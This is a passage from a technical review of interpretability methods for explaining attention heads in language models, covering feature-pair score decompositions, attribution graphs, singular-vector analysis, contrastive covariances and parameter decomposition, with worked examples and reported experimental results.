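Where a head attends depends on the differences between scores, so a large term may have little effect if competing sources share it. Suppose the text had also mentioned an Aunt Jane, and "Jane" activates the aunt feature as strongly as "Sue" does but doesn't follow "Mary". The score of "Jane" is 0.3 + 3 + 0.6 = 3.9. "Sue" leads by 6, so it gets about 400 times the weight. The aunt feature adds 3 to both scores, which helps both names against ordinary words but doesn't affect the choice between them. An analyst who read only the score of "Sue"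 would count this term as a third of the explanation. Expanding the difference between the two scores avoids this mistake and is no harder, because the difference is also linear in the keys. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for every source, but they have no automatic way to pick out the competing sources that matter.

### Separating the average from the specific

Some of a head's preferences do not depend on the particular text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates them by first computing the average residual-stream vector μ_i at each position over a dataset. It then trains a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary shared by several layers, on the difference between each vector and this average. Writing each vector as an average part plus a specific part splits the score into four. The numbers here are made up, for one source directly before the destination and another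 ten tokens back:

| Query part | Key part | What it describes | One back | Ten back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | average | preference for certain positions | 3 | 0 |
| average | specific | sources that attract attention from any destination | 0 | 1 |
| specific | average | destinations that raise scores generally | 2 | 2 |
| specific | specific | particular pairs of features | 0 | 5 |
| total | | | 5 | 8 |

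The source ten tokens back gets 0.95 of the attention. Without the last part it would get only 0.12, so here the match in content outweighs the head's usual preference for nearby tokens. The third part is the same for both sources, so it cancels in the softmax. The paper reports that this part is usually close to uniform in practice.

The researchers tested the split on a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Most feature pairs had small coefficients, and in one example a single pair was much stronger than all the others. If this is typical, a short list of pairs could approximate a whole attention pattern. But the evidence consists of example texts from a very small model, and the same analysis has not yet been done for the output-value circuit.

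The error term ε can also be large. In the same model, replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered over 90 per cent of the first feed-forward block's benefit but only 13 per cent of the last one's. In an attention score, errors in the query and the key compound. If a dictionary captures 90 per cent of the relevant component in each, feature pairs account for 81 per cent of the score. For a score of 10, the missing 1.9 changes the source's exponential in the softmax by a factor of almost 7.

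### Why the head attended there

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic's researchers had introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. In these graphs, sparse replacements called transcoders stand in for the feed-forward blocks. Each node is an active feature and each edge is the effect of one feature on a later one. To make the effects add up exactly, the researchers held the attention patterns fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done in their frozen runs. When attention carries an edge across one layer, from feature k at source j to feature l at destination i, its size is

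```
Σ_h z_k(j) z_l(i) · (f_lᵀ W_OV,h f_k) · a_ij,h
```

The formula uses the recorded attention weight a_ij,h, so W_QK doesn't appear in it. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This edge showed what the heads moved, but not why they attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Because the edge was a sum over heads, it also didn't show which heads were responsible.

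Kamath and colleagues therefore record each head's term in the sum, which they call its head loading, and expand the scores of the heads with the largest loadings. To do this, they must limit how many layers an edge can cross. With three layers of ten heads each, a path can use one head or none per layer, which already gives 11³ = 1,331 possible paths between two positions. Training a separate autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer splits every path into steps of one layer. However, effects through the feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt they studied.

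The heads in the "Sally" example combined two searches at the second "Aunt", one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had written at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt", much like the previous-token head in a two-layer model. But the earlier heads found "Aunt" by matching first names with titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". The researchers did not examine how position contributed, though it would matter if a text contained several titled names.

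To test this account, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their keys. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". Producing this effect required changing about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

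In another case, the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small) and answers "grand" (large). The heads responsible for this step respond to "opposite" features in the query. Reducing those features made the model predict synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar division between the two circuits in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. Features for contrast are among those that drive the query, and the output-value circuit turns a representation of "large" into one of "small".

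When a prompt asks whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and when the colour is red, it answers "No". The method also showed that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does.

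In this case, a statistic from the one-layer analysis agrees with the features. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in heads that detect a fit and mostly negative in heads that detect a conflict. The explanation is incomplete for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The heads attended to a "correct answer" feature at the right option, but reconstruction errors hid how the model had computed that feature.

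### Testing a head on more than one prompt

Explaining one attention weight does not establish what a head does in general. Luger and colleagues examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku over a broad range of text and found one with three unrelated functions. It connects the parts of split words, newlines to earlier newlines, and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that the head did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

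They had more success predicting the head from the "Ivory" example. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This effect comes directly from the weights. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After W_Q and W_K are applied, the average is −0.47, while the average for cities elsewhere is about zero.

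Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight between "Ivory" and "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the explanation, but the median is well below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast or its tokens must matter too. Many ordinary examples did not fit the pattern clearly, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

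### Finding directions in the weights

Singular value decomposition can divide a head without a trained dictionary. It writes W_QK as a sum of simple comparisons, each with one direction for the query and one for the key:

```
W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k w_kᵀ      s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(w_k · x_j)
```

The score of a head of width 64 is exactly the sum of at most 64 terms. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies this decomposition to extended versions of both circuits and trains a mask that indicates how much each direction contributes to a task. It studies heads that earlier work identified in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task and a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one. Different directions in one head had different functions, and the first direction consistently detected the start of the text. It also scales output-value directions related to gender to test their effect.

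The difficulty is that singular vectors within a head are always at right angles, and features need not be. Even with features at right angles, the decomposition can be ambiguous. Suppose a head compares f_1 with g_1 and f_2 with g_2, both with strength 4. The same matrix also equals

```
4 · (f_1 + f_2)/√2 · (g_1 + g_2)ᵀ/√2  +  4 · (f_1 − f_2)/√2 · (g_1 − g_2)ᵀ/√2
```

so an algorithm may return mixtures of the two features. If the strengths were 6 and 3, it would separate them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) investigates when the vectors can be trusted, using a toy head that learns to attend when chosen pairs of features are present. The right answer is known there, which is what real models lack. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for low-dimensional signals, but specifically for those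 that cause a head to attend to a token.

### Comparing matched and unmatched pairs

If researchers already know which feature they are interested in, they can find its directions by comparison. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries with keys that match in the feature and with keys that don't, and keep everything else the same. They average the matrix q kᵀ over each group and subtract:

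```
ΔC = average of q kᵀ (match) − average of q kᵀ (no match)
```

Suppose a query is (z_1, z_2), where both numbers are independently +1 or −1. The matching key is the same vector, and the other key reverses only z_1. The two averages are then

```
match:  [ 1  0 ]      no match:  [ -1  0 ]      ΔC:  [ 2  0 ]
        [ 0  1 ]                 [  0  1 ]           [ 0  0 ]
```

The second property cancels, and a singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the direction of the first. The diagonal entries of ΔC sum to 2, which is how much the match raises the average dot product.

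Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads of width 8 or 16, trained to retrieve one of 16 items by two hidden properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head mixed the two properties, and the method no longer separated them correctly.

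In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the researchers selected three heads that find the items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. When the researchers swapped the keys' components in this five-dimensional space between a requested item and another item, much of the attention moved to the other item. Swapping five random dimensions had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the heads must also use other features.

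In a second test, the model read a description of nine objects in nine boxes and had to name the box that held one of them. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time. They used two or three dimensions for the order of the pairs and nine or ten for the identity of the object. Changing both the order and the identity moved most of the attention to another box. The researchers also applied the method to Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

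This method can find only features that somebody has thought of in advance. When two of the recovered spaces overlap, each one's share of the score depends on which the analyst removes first.

### Dividing the parameters themselves

All of these methods take one head at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each weight matrix of a layer, across all its heads, into simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training favours decompositions in which only a few subcomponents matter on any given input. It also requires that the model's output not change much when the others are removed in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage.

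For the value matrix, let r_c be the direction that subcomponent c reads, and w_c,h the part of its output that goes to head h. Its contribution at destination i is

```
Σ_h W_O,h w_c,h Σ_j a_ij,h (r_c · x_j)
```

Several heads can carry the same reading r_c · x_j, each weighting the sources by its own attention pattern. A separate W_OV for each head would split this single function across the heads.

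The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 possible subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at each position. In the second layer, every query and key subcomponent had weights in more than one head, and the value and output subcomponents were similarly spread. Large weights alone are weak evidence of a shared function, so the researchers also tested one case by removal.

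One head in that layer attends to the previous token more than any other head does, but several others also attend to it. The interaction between a query subcomponent that matters on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key subcomponent that matters on 99.8 per cent is strongest at short distances. When the researchers removed this interaction from the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a substantial amount of it. Studying the main previous-token head alone would have revealed only part of the mechanism.

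The decomposition is less reliable under harder tests. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and a version with only the important subcomponents had 2.94, about what the original had reached after 12 per cent of its training. An algorithm also searched for the most damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if the predictions are identical) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but they concede that the decomposition is not at all robust at this level.

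| Method | What it requires | Language models | Causal test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| feature pairs | a dictionary for each layer | Claude 3.5 Haiku | changing features on selected prompts | whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct |
| singular vectors | the weights, and masks trained on a task | GPT-2 small | scaling single directions | features that are not at right angles |
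| contrastive covariances | matched prompts for a known feature | Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-4B | swapping parts of keys | features nobody tested for |
| parameter decomposition | training on the whole model | one with 67 million parameters | removing subcomponents | effects that appear only under harder removals |

Rotary encoding complicates all four. It gives each distance between tokens its own query-key matrix, so a fixed feature table or a single set of singular vectors is accurate only at one distance. Covariances of rotated queries and keys average over whatever distances the prompts contain. Bushnaq and colleagues include the rotation and calculate a separate strength for each distance, which let them recognise the previous-token pair.

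A simpler way to check whether heads share a function is to remove them as a group. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters from six random starting points, and each run used different heads to retrieve a code word from the text. In one run, removing four heads reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu also reports induction circuits of three to six heads in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but the three largest models scored only 1 to 5 per cent on the synthetic induction test before any heads were removed.

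Such shared functions do not amount to superposition across heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that superposition across heads also occurs, but they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model.

### What carries over from one layer

A head's two circuits act on the vectors it receives exactly as they do in a one-layer model, so some limits apply at any depth. For example, in the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", the causal mask prevents the vector at "keep" from depending on whether "in" or "at" comes later. The direct effect of a head that attends to "keep" therefore still favours the same ending after "in" as after "at".

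The full model can still get both phrases right with one head per layer. A first-layer head can copy "keep" to the position of "in" or "at", where a feed-forward block can combine the two words into a feature for the whole phrase. A later head that attends to this position can then raise the logit of only the correct ending. Similarly, one head with a fixed query and a linear read-out cannot compute the XOR of two features that vary independently at two source positions. But if an earlier layer has already computed the XOR and stored it at one of those positions, the head only needs to copy it.

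The exact head counts and the bounds on input length therefore apply to first-layer heads, where each source contains a single token and its position. For later heads, an analyst can apply the same arguments to the features at each position, after checking which features depend on several tokens.

In the cases that Luger and colleagues studied, the output-value circuit often remained simple while the query-key circuit became more abstract. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query-key circuit matched the sound of the line endings, but its output-value circuit copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Another head, which helps to select answers in multiple-choice questions, also copies relevant content in many other settings, such as dialogue. The features that mark this content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, and W_K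 maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on every example.
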